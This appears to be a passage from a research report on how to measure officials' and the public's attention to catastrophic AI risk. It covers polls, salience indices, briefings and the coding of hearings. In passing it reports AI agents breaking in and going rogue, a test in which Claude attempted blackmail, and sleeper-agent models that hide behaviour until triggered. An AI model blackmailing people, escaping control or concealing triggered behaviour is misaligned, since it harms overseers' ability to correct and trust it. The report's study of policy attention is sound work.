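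Walgrave, Stuart Soroka and Michiel Nuytemans (2008) applied this kind of analysis to Belgium in the 1990s. They found that the media influenced parliament's agenda somewhat more than the government's. Newspapers had more influence than television, and the effect was larger for crime and the environment than for foreign or economic policy. If this carries over to AI, coverage of break-ins by AI agents should influence legislators more than coverage of chip exports. In the United States, George Edwards and Dan Wood (1999) found that presidents mostly reacted to media attention, but that on domestic issues presidents and the media influenced each other.

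This method can make coverage look influential when it was only faster. Reporters can cover a breach the same day, while a committee may take two months to arrange a hearing, so coverage would appear to lead even if the breach alone had prompted the hearing. Legislators sometimes move quickly too. Two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring shutdown controls the same week the companies announced the source of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the bill was already in preparation.

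There is also evidence that AI coverage follows government action. Shen found that the articles behind the largest peaks in one of the *Journal* series mostly reported on government action, such as the EU's AI law, presidential orders and state legislation, along with companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen examined only selected peaks and did not test timing, but the finding makes it hard to treat all coverage as pressure on governments.

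An estimate that adds news coverage to hearings and laws can count the same attention twice. A report on a new law mostly repeats attention that the estimate has already counted under legislation. A media storm that leads to hearings may have had most of its useful effect through them, so adding its full value to theirs would double-count some of that effect. The simplest precaution is to leave reports on hearings and laws out of the news total, and to count only the effects that the remaining stories have outside the legislature.

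## Measuring how much the public cares

In autumn 2026, between 1% and 84% of Americans appeared to be concerned about AI, depending on what pollsters asked. Only some of their questions measure salience, so an estimate of public attention has to start by choosing one that does.

### Four kinds of poll question

Pollsters can find out four different things about an issue:

- What people name unprompted. For Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a monthly series, interviewers ask Americans to name the country's main problem and offer no list of answers.
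- How important people rate the issue on a list. Pew Research Center (2026) gave registered voters 16 issues and asked how important each was to their vote in the November midterm elections.
- Whether people worry about it. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes an October survey with the polling firm Ipsos, which asked voters about the dangers of AI.
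- Which policy they favour. Quinnipiac University asked voters about candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*.

The first two kinds measure salience, though imperfectly. Worry is different, because someone can fear an asteroid strike without caring what any candidate says about it. A policy preference shows which way people lean but not how much they care, since a voter may favour safety tests when an interviewer mentions them and never think about them again.

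National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports a question of the second kind, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about Congress's priorities. The table lists this question with the others.

| Question | Answer for AI | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important problem, unprompted (Gallup, September) | 1% named computers or technology | 31% named an economic problem |
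| Very important to midterm vote (Pew Research Center) | 44% | 84% for the economy |
| High priority for Congress (AP-NORC, in National Herald) | About 40% for new AI laws | About 80% for lower living costs |
| Could get out of control and endanger humankind (Reuters) | 62% | None |
| Threat to American workers (Reuters) | 84% | 60% for illegal immigration |
| More likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails (Quinnipiac, in WSHU) | Nearly 75% | None |

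Gallup's figure covers all adults and the others cover voters, but that difference is far too small to explain the range. AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues on Pew's list, just behind abortion and gun policy. It was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34% of those who preferred Republicans.

In AP-NORC polling, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), but only about four in ten voters wanted AI laws to be a high priority for Congress. The first question asked about human control alongside other aims for AI policy, such as innovation and competition with China, while the second asked about AI laws alongside living costs and the war with Iran. Because political attention is scarce, the second question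 is a better guide to how much of it voters want AI to get.

### Why so few people name AI

Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It has no separate category for AI. The nearest, "Advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in April, August and September 2026 and less than 0.5% in the other months from January. In July, that was fewer than six of the 1,200 adults Gallup interviewed.

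Gallup's coders may have put some answers about AI in other categories. In September, 1% of people named unemployment or jobs, and 5% gave answers in the "other" non-economic category. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total would be about 7%.

In 2005 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien criticised the question for mixing up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. People who care a great deal about the economy have little reason to name it while it is doing well. In Gallup's polls, 86% of Americans named an economic problem in February 2009, during the financial crisis, but only 10% did in January 2020. The economy had probably not become so much less important to them. The figure was even lower in July 2020, at 9%, despite a recent severe recession, because the pandemic had become the more obvious answer.

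A rise in the share of people who name AI could therefore mean that AI has become more important to them, that it is causing more trouble, or that other problems have eased. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" doesn't solve this. When Wlezien and Will Jennings later compared the two wordings in Britain, people answered them in much the same way.

The criticism applies especially to catastrophic AI risk, because Gallup asks about problems facing the country today. Someone who fears a disaster in 2040 might still answer "prices". Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, makes a related point in an article by Rowland (2026), in *Poll*. She says everyone feels price rises immediately, whereas government debt is more abstract and people don't think about it in their daily lives.

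Ranking explains much of the remaining gap. Suppose every voter considers AI very important but ranks it fourth, behind prices, bad government and immigration. Then all of them would rate it very important when given a list of issues, but nobody would include it in their top three and almost nobody would name it unprompted. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but its totals are about 133%, or four answers for every three people, so it rarely records a fourth concern.

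Asking people to name a topic rather than a problem probably helps a little. Pew also asked voters what they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. According to Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian report, 29% named economic matters and no other category got more than 9%, so AI got 9% or less.

AI also rarely appears among the leading unprompted answers in other countries. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, the most common themes were the economy, work, politics and safety.

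The unprompted question is still useful because it shows whether an issue has displaced others in people's minds. AI had not done so by September 2026. Small changes mean little, though, because with 1,200 people in each sample, a rise from 1% to 2% could easily be chance.

### Lists and answer scales

Voters can't pick an issue that a poll doesn't list. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) gives results for eight issues that likely voters could pick as the most important, from the economy at 48% to energy policy at 1%. AI is not among them. The eight results add up to 95%, so the poll doesn't show how many voters would have picked AI if Rasmussen had offered it.

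A longer list of issues also tends to lower each issue's share. The poll in Rowland's article asked voters to choose three issues from 21, up from 19 in an earlier round in March. If voters chose at random, that change would lower the average issue's share from 15.8% to 14.3%. The share choosing inflation still rose from 37% to 46%, so that increase was probably real. A fall of one or two points for another issue would be harder to interpret.

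Rating each issue separately avoids this competition, but the ratings bunch together at the top. Before the 2018 midterms, Gallup (2018) found that most voters called 11 of 12 issues extremely or very important. After the 2026 midterms, Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, reported that more than half of voters called corruption "crucial" to their vote, slightly more than said the same about living costs. Asked in the same AP survey for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

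Survey results also depend on how strongly the top answer is worded. In a Gallup (2024) election poll, 52% of voters called the economy extremely important, but 90% called it either extremely or very important. Pew's 84% for the economy in 2026 is the share who said "very". Gallup's figure that October was only 50% (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*) because it counts only "extremely". If the share for AI fell in the same proportion, Pew's 44% would become about 26% on Gallup's scale. That drop would not be evidence that the public had lost interest.

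People also tend to favour options near the start of a written list or the end of a spoken one, so Gallup read the issues in its 2024 survey in random order. For a question on the country's direction, AP-NORC Center (2026) simply reversed the order of the answers for half of its 2,140 respondents.

Importance ratings, like unprompted answers, can rise and fall with the news. Gallup (2022) found that 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important in June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. By October the figure had fallen 17 points, and Congress had passed a gun violence law in the meantime. The weeks after a breach are therefore a poor baseline for public concern about AI, as they are for news coverage.

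### Wording and the habit of agreeing

Questions about AI and jobs show how much wording matters. The wider and vaguer the threat, the more people see it:

- 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers in October 2026.
- 53% of Americans feared that it could put them or someone in their household out of work, in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), which reports a June poll.
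- 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

These polls covered different groups at different times, but that alone probably doesn't explain a threefold gap. People can believe that AI will hurt workers in general and still expect to keep their own jobs. An estimate based on the first figure would make public concern look much more intense than one based on the last.

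The word "could" has a similar effect in questions about catastrophe. A voter who puts the chance of AI endangering humankind at 1% can truthfully say that it could happen, and so can one who puts it at 90%. This may be why the answers have barely changed, even though news coverage of AI has grown greatly. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% of Americans believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. In October 2026, the figure for a similar question was 62% of voters. Such questions can show that worry is widespread, but they would be a poor way to detect a change in attention.

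Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call agreement or acquiescence bias. In the 2023 poll, 61% agreed that AI could threaten civilisation, 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). Let a be the share of people who would agree with any statement, and p the share of everyone else who really see a threat:

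share who agree = a + (1 − a)p

If a, the share of people who agree with any statement they are read, is 10%, then p, the share of everyone else who think AI threatens civilisation, is about 57%, a little below the 61% in the headline. A pollster can find a by reading half the sample the opposite statement, that AI does not threaten civilisation. If everyone else has a definite view, the shares agreeing with each statement will add up to 1 + a. For example, if 61% agree with the first statement and 49% with its opposite, a is 10%. If many people are undecided, the calculation needs another term. A simpler solution is to ask people to choose between two opposing views.

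Quinnipiac's poll question seems to have let voters choose AI guardrails without giving anything up, though its analyst Tim Malloy describes it as a choice between a candidate who wants guardrails and one who wants to move fast. A voter can be "more likely" to support the candidate who wants guardrails and still vote for the other one because of taxes, so the result is weak evidence of how many votes the issue would move.

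### Data centres

Many Americans now encounter AI as a data centre proposed near their home. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported data centres in their area, while 8% liked them for it. Republicans who disliked these leaders outnumbered those who liked them by about three to one. In Quinnipiac's poll, nearly three quarters of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, including 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats.

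The issue also seems to have influenced votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their decision, although other issues mattered more. That is higher than the 44% who had told Pew that AI was very important to their vote. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but data centres may matter more to voters than AI itself.

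This is a reasonable measure of how salient the AI industry is, but a bad measure of concern about catastrophic risk. Malloy says that opponents had immediate worries about the environment, noise and energy use, all of which could arise from a data centre that ran only video streaming. However, CBS found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. The exit poll can't show whether distrust of AI led people to oppose data centres or the reverse.

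Some polls combine AI and data centers in a single answer option. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to voters, and 6% put "Artificial intelligence/data centers" among their top three. This answer doesn't show whether the staff were thinking of electricity bills or of systems that escape human control.

### A better set of questions

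A survey designed to measure the salience of catastrophic AI risk could ask five questions, in this order:

1. What are the most important problems facing this country? The interviewer records up to three answers in full and codes AI answers as jobs, data centres, catastrophic risk or other.
2. How important is each of these issues to your vote? The list appears in random order, with separate items for AI and jobs, data centres, and preventing AI from causing mass deaths or escaping human control.
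3. Which three of these issues are most important to you?
4. How worried are you that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years: very, somewhat, not very or not at all?
5. Should the government require safety tests for the most powerful AI systems even if this delays useful products, or should it leave testing to the companies?

The open question has to come first, because the other questions mention AI and would remind people of it. Half the sample should get the two policies in question 5 in the opposite order. Question 5 also mentions a cost, so agreeing with the tests is slightly stronger evidence of support than it would be without one.

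The wording should then stay the same every time, as it does for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's core AI questions. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results for about 1,300 adults in February and March and about the same number in June and July, from a randomly sampled online panel. Two rounds a year would miss short bursts of interest, but they are enough to establish a normal level. A pollster could add a round after a major incident.

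### Turning answers into an index

The first three questions can be combined by giving each respondent a single score for catastrophic AI risk:

- 3 points for naming it unprompted
- 2 points for not naming it but choosing it among the top three issues
- 1 point for only rating it very important
- 0 points otherwise

index = 100 × total points ÷ (3 × number of respondents)

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000, ten people name the risk, 60 others put it in their top three and another 300 only rate it very important. They score 450 points out of a possible 3,000, so the index is 15. If a breach then raises the number who name the risk to 50 and the number who only put it in their top three to 100, while the last group stays at 300, the index rises to about 22. Chance would normally move each result by only a point or two, so this change would be easy to detect.

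The points are a judgement, like the consequence weights for laws. Someone who thinks only top concerns count could use 10, 3 and 1 instead. The same two surveys would then score about 6 and 11 out of 100, and the breach would appear to have nearly doubled public attention rather than raised it by less than half. Reporting both versions shows readers how much the result depends on this choice.

The index should exclude worry and policy preferences. Answers to the worry question have hardly changed in three years, and adding policy support would count everyone who favours a rule as caring about it. Question 5 can measure the direction of opinion separately.

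Existing polls allow only a rough calculation for AI as a whole. It assumes that the 1% in Gallup's technology category all meant AI and would also have rated it very important, and that Pew's 44% applies to the same population. If nobody else put AI in their top three, the index would be 15. If everyone who rated AI very important put it in their top three, the index would be 30. By the same method, the economy scores between 49 and 66. AI's score includes voters who were thinking about jobs or data centres, so catastrophic risk alone would score lower, perhaps much lower.

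## Keeping separate accounts for officials and the public

An estimate needs separate accounts of elite and mass attention, because the time officials spend on AI and public concern about it can rise and fall independently. Elite attention comes from legislators, ministers, senior officials and their staff. Mass attention comes from the general public and is visible in polls, searches, protests and votes.

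### What each kind of attention can do

Suppose a government wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Somebody has to define an incident, set a deadline, choose an agency to receive the reports and decide how to punish a company that hides one. A few well-informed staff can settle these details in weeks, and public concern can't replace their work. But legislators are more likely to grant lobbyists an exemption that would make the rule useless when they expect nobody to notice. A later government also risks little by repealing a rule that voters don't know exists.

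Voters can sometimes make rules themselves. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. A yes-or-no vote works well for deciding whether a town should allow a data centre, but it would be a poor way to design a test for dangerous capabilities. Public concern also has less effect where legislators make the decision. Nichols (2026) reports in *GOP's lost week* that a Senate vote on data centres driving up energy costs failed on September 30, 2026.

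### Quiet politics

The best-known account of what happens when the public isn't watching is Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a political science study of the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and reorganisations, but the public rarely follows the rules on them. Parties and legislatures mostly stay away too, which leaves organised managers to shape the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not to campaign donations. A chapter of the book, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), sums up the finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

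Culpepper (2021) explains why in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*. Voters have limited attention, so they can discipline a government on only a few issues. On the rest, officials often defer to committees of experts, many of whom work for companies or were appointed by them. Press coverage can change this by convincing a government that voters are watching. *Quiet politics* (2011), an essay on the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest. The subject was dull and technical until the collapse of Enron made it prominent, and business then lost much of its control over the outcome. The survey of Brussels lobbyists described earlier fits this account, since heavy coverage removed the advantage that groups with many staff had.

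Business can still win when an issue has the public's attention. Culpepper notes that Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but defeated an inheritance tax, partly by persuading journalists and voters that it would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Quiet deals don't always favour business, and research he cites found that powerful Danish trade unions also benefited from them.

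AI companies also disagree with each other about regulation, and Culpepper expects officials' reliance on business experts to be challenged more when business is divided. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that OpenAI was urging Congress in June 2026 to build on existing state laws, including a relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported. But the industry was also lobbying for relief from differing state rules. The elite account should therefore record what visitors asked for as well as how long officials spent with them.

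### The case for leaving details to experts

A technical rule may be easier to adopt before the parties have taken sides on it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois from 2019 to 2022. They found that both parties often supported early measures, partly because neither party was identified with the issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder once AI was tied to existing partisan disputes and lobbying became better coordinated.

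Jacobson and her colleagues suggest that prominent subjects may be more prone to partisan conflict but also harder for interest groups or technical experts to capture. Publicity for a technical rule may therefore help protect it from lobbyists but cost it votes from one party. The case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't show how often quiet expert advice failed. They also don't establish that public attention caused the later polarisation.

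Congress tried a closed process in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. The resulting report recommended at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the format at the time, think secrecy contributed to the failure because neither journalists nor voters understood the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The Senate also held public hearings on AI in the same period without passing a broad AI law, so openness alone was not enough.

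Senator Mark Warner told AP that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". If he is right, officials may need to draft a good bill while the public isn't interested, then wait for an event that makes voters demand action.

### Whether legislators follow the public

The most detailed evidence on this comes from social media. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) uses 651,116 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2013 and 2014. It also uses tweets from 10,000 supporters of each party, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, about 25,000 randomly chosen American users and 36 large media organisations.

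A statistical model sorted the legislators' tweets into 100 topics, from which the team derived 46 political issues. For each group, they calculated Y, the share of its attention that went to an issue each day, and converted it to log odds:

Z = ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y))

They then predicted each group's Z from every group's Z over the previous seven days, with a separate constant for each issue. This extends the method researchers use to test whether news coverage precedes hearings. The table shows the extra attention the model predicts from Congress, added up over 15 days, after a group's attention to an issue rises from 0% to 10%.

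| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress, one-time rise | Democrats, lasting rise | Republicans in Congress, one-time rise | Republicans, lasting rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 points | about 7 | about 3 | similar to Democrats |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
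| General public | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Legislators' influence on the public was weaker. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention by ten points, Republican supporters raised theirs by only 1.25 points in response. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators follow the public more than they lead it, but that they mainly follow their own supporters.

They say they find little evidence that legislators respond to the general public. That seems too strong, because in most of the table's comparisons the general public's effect is at least half as large as that of party supporters. Their better argument is that a ten-point rise among the general public hardly ever happens, because most people pay so little attention to politics.

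The team also modelled each issue separately to see whether salience mattered. Legislators responded more to their own supporters on issues those supporters discussed often, but showed no such pattern with the general public. Earlier research found a broader connection. Jones and Baumgartner showed that congressional hearings on the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade rose and fell with public concern, though their polls were too infrequent to show which moved first. Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that presidents responded to opinion particularly on issues close to people's daily lives. On that evidence, worries about electricity bills should move politicians more easily than worries about a future loss of control.

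This research has limits as a guide to AI. The 46 topics came from legislators' own tweets, so they could not include an issue that Congress ignored completely, and AI was not among them. An outside event could also have prompted supporters to tweet first and legislators a day later. Above all, tweeting about an issue takes far less effort than legislating on it.

Even so, the findings are a good reason to track the public's attention separately for each party. Democratic voters were much more likely than Republican voters to tell Pew that AI was very important to their vote. If legislators mostly follow their own supporters, a national average would overstate the pressure on Republican legislators and understate it on Democratic ones.

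### Briefings and private meetings

Much elite attention never appears in counts of hearings or speeches. On September 16, 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress privately at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other planned speakers, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Asked afterwards how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

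Because this was a briefing and not a hearing, it left no transcript or sworn testimony. Advance publicity is also an unreliable guide to who came. Almost everyone who attended was a Democrat, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to SBS's Korean report *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Sanders had invited both parties, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had described the event beforehand as bipartisan.

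SBS also describes negotiations that a count of hearings would not include. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped to advance legislation on catastrophic risk and was working closely with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Kennedy separately asked the Senate to quickly pass a bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control, but Rand Paul blocked it by refusing unanimous consent, which shows that one senator's opinion can matter more than the number of people at a briefing.

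Company executives also meet privately with leaders. Semafor reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI met the House Speaker and the Senate minority leader in June. Anthropic's Dario Amodei met Thune in his office on September 28, two days before Nichols reported it. These meetings can continue when formal business stops. The Senate was in recess until September 14 while reports of rogue agents accumulated, so it could hold few hearings whatever its members thought. However, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, believed that politicians really were focused on other things, so we shouldn't assume that a quiet month always hides private work.

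### Staff and surveys of legislators

Staff who specialise in AI are a steadier measure than briefings, because they keep working on the subject between crises. A researcher can count them from staff directories and ask what fraction of their time they spend on AI. Their knowledge also matters. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reports that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. A Senate aide could therefore be writing rules for systems she has never used at work.

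Existing surveys of legislators are less informative than they seem. The largest recent one, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covers local officials instead of members of Congress. It polled 524 elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

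These results show which way officials lean, but not how much time they give to AI. The results also provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, since the main findings concern harms such as surveillance, misinformation and job losses.

Low response rates are a more serious problem. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices, or about 2%. The sample had slightly more Republicans than the full group but resembled it in most other respects. It could still contain far too many people interested in AI. If 10% of legislators followed AI closely, and 8% of them replied compared with 1.1% of the others, the interested legislators would make up about 45% of the sample.

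A general survey with a few questions on AI should reduce this bias, because interest in AI has less influence on who replies. Ohio has an anonymous poll of its legislators on major policy issues. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 40 members answered in March and that 73% of the Democrats wanted federal regulation. The published percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 73% would be only 11 people.

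### Leaders' speeches

National legislative records also omit speeches at international meetings. On September 23, 2026, Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio briefed the UN Security Council, and Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024.

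The governments' replies differed. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the British foreign secretary promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, while the American representative opposed a global regulator and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation. The day before, President Trump had used his General Assembly speech to reject global control of AI. All of this was elite attention, but it would be wrong to count every speech as support for safety rules.

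### Sampling what the record misses

No single source covers all this activity, so a researcher should combine several and keep the same ones each year.

| Indicator | How to sample it | Bias that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Briefings and meetings | Check calendars, lobbying records and press reports for a fixed list of leaders and committee members, then ask their offices what is missing | Famous guests attract coverage, and secret briefings stay hidden |
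| Staff specialists | Count full-time equivalents from directories once a year and interview a random sample | Job titles may not match the work people do |
| Legislators' views | Add questions on hours spent and types of risk to a general survey | People who dislike surveys still don't reply, and others exaggerate their interest |
| Leaders' speeches | Code every leader's speech at the same annual meeting, including those that omit AI | Speeches reflect what leaders want others to hear |
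| Social media posts | Classify all posts by a fixed list of members | Staff may write them, and posting takes little time |

For the last row, Hemphill, Russell and Schöpke-Gonzalez have already trained a program to detect which policy areas members of Congress tweet about. The program builds on the Comparative Agendas Project, which should make its results easier to compare with counts of hearings.

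The sample should include members with no known interest in AI as well as the leaders and committee chairs who shape bills. Suppose 35 leading members of Congress spend ten hours a month on AI and the other 500 spend one hour. Interviewing 20 members from each group and averaging all 40 answers would give 5.5 hours. Weighting each group by its size gives the correct average, about 1.6 hours.

All these methods work best in countries where officials' calendars and speeches are fairly open. Measuring attention within China's leadership requires different evidence. Even in Washington, a total for private meetings is best treated as a lower limit.

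### Why a single total misleads

Suppose a researcher scores the attention that officials and the public each pay to two policies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Officials know a great deal about incident reporting, but few voters have heard of it. The reverse is true of limits on data centres. For each policy, the two scores add up to 100.

A law needs a workable text and enough public pressure to overcome organised opposition. As a simple model, let E be the elite score and M the mass score:

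chance of a law = (E ÷ 100) × (M ÷ 100)

| Policy | Elite | Mass | Total | Chance of a law | With 10 more elite points | With 10 more mass points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | 80 | 20 | 100 | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| Data centre limits | 20 | 80 | 100 | 16% | 24% | 18% |

A donor who saw only the totals would consider the two policies equally neglected and might fund the same work on both. In this model, a public campaign adds eight percentage points to the chance of an incident reporting law and two to the chance of data centre limits. Funding for expert drafting adds two points to the first and eight to the second. A third policy that scored 50 on each account would also total 100, but its chance of becoming law would be 25%.

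The numbers are invented, and a different formula would give different gains. For instance, if no company opposed incident reporting, public pressure might be unnecessary and the chance of a law would be 80%. A campaign could then do harm by making the rule a partisan issue. The right formula depends on who opposes the policy and how strongly, which is another reason to keep the accounts separate.

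### When to combine the accounts

Adding the two accounts is reasonable when the two kinds of attention are at least rough substitutes, meaning that either could achieve what a grant is meant to achieve. If the aim is a committee hearing, for example, an interested chair might arrange one without public pressure, and a large protest might persuade a reluctant chair to hold one.

A researcher can safely combine the two accounts to rank policies when one policy scores higher on both, because it will come first under any positive weights. If the accounts disagree, the researcher can report the weight at which the ranking changes. Suppose one policy scores 60 for elite attention and 30 for mass attention, while another scores 40 and 90. The first ranks higher only if a point of elite attention is worth more than three points of mass attention. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

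Before calculating a total, the researcher should separate attention that supports safety measures from attention that opposes them. The researcher should also remove overlaps, because officials spend some of their hours on AI in response to public concern, as when news coverage leads to hearings.

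## Discounting attention to jobs, bias and competitiveness

A committee that spends a morning on copyright has paid attention to AI, but it has probably done little to prevent a catastrophe. An estimate of how neglected catastrophic AI risk is should therefore count only part of the attention that AI receives. Three adjustments determine how much:

- Relevance share (r) is the fraction of an item's content that concerns catastrophic AI risk.
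- Spillover (s) is the fraction of attention to other AI issues that also helps to reduce catastrophic risk.
- Direction is whether the attention supports, is neutral towards or opposes measures against the risk.

For an item that takes up A hours:

effective attention = A × [r + s(1 − r)]

Suppose a committee spends ten hours on AI, including one on catastrophic risk, and 20% of its attention to other AI issues spills over to catastrophic risk. Its effective attention is 10 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 2.8 hours. The researcher then sorts those hours by direction. Of the attention that opposes safety measures, s is the fraction that obstructs them.

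### Coding each adjustment

The most exact way to find the relevance share of a hearing is to mark every passage on catastrophic risk and divide the number of words in those passages by the number of words about AI. Coders should count each answer together with its question. For a law, they should look only at what it requires, so a bill that opened with a warning about extinction but only funded scholarships would have a relevance share of zero. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues report in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that AGORA's annotators already work this way, ignoring preambles, passing mentions and anything unrelated to AI.

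Scoring topics is quicker than counting words in long reports. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the benefits and risks discussed in official reports by scoring each topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing and 2 if it was discussed in substance. These scores can also give a rough relevance share. If a report scores 2 for jobs, 2 for bias, 1 for privacy and 1 for AI-designed weapons, and only the weapons topic is relevant, its relevance share is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%.

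The result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes an expert survey that counted economic losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. Under that definition, inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that stayed above a 10% threshold even with better safeguards. A hearing on mass unemployment could therefore have a relevance share near 100%, but its share here is zero because losing a job is neither mass death nor a lasting loss of human control.

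Coders will also disagree more about some labels than others. Arnold and colleagues had two pairs of annotators apply all 77 of AGORA's codes to the same 21 documents. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 overall but only 0.43 for the least reliable code. A good average could therefore hide poor agreement on catastrophic risk, so agreement on that label needs to be reported separately.

Nobody has measured spillover, so a written scale is the best a researcher can do for now. The values below are my judgements:

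| Spillover | What the attention leaves behind |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing of use against catastrophic risk |
| 0.1 | Officials who know more about how AI systems work and fail |
| 0.3 | Staff, data or procedures that a safety regulator could reuse |
| 0.6 | Legal powers over the companies that build the most advanced systems |

Coders should code direction by what a speaker wants done, whatever the tone. A senator who sounds terrified but proposes nothing counts as neutral, while one who calmly argues that safety tests would let China win counts as opposed.

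### One hearing, coded by subject

In mid-2025 a House committee held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Some members asked about subjects very different from competition with China, but anyone coding the hearing from its title would put it under that category and give it a relevance share of zero.

Thirteen members raised 28 subjects between them, by a count that uses a detailed summary of the hearing instead of the official transcript. Someone with the transcript might divide a few questions differently. Five subjects clearly concerned loss of control or what could lead to it:

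- Raja Krishnamoorthi asked about recent findings of misbehaviour by AI models.
- Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had attempted blackmail.
- Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them.
- Jill Tokuda raised superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that carry out their own AI research.

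Another five were borderline: international limits on extreme uses of AI, whether safety work slows progress, the mistakes Congress might make in a world with human-level AI, the race to superintelligence, and cyberattacks that use AI. The remaining 18 included chip smuggling, immigration, jobs, and Chinese models.

| Rule | Share of 28 subjects | Share of 13 members who raised one |
| --- | --- | --- |
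| Clear cases only | 5, or 18% | 4, or 31% |
| Clear and borderline cases | 10, or 36% | 8, or 62% |

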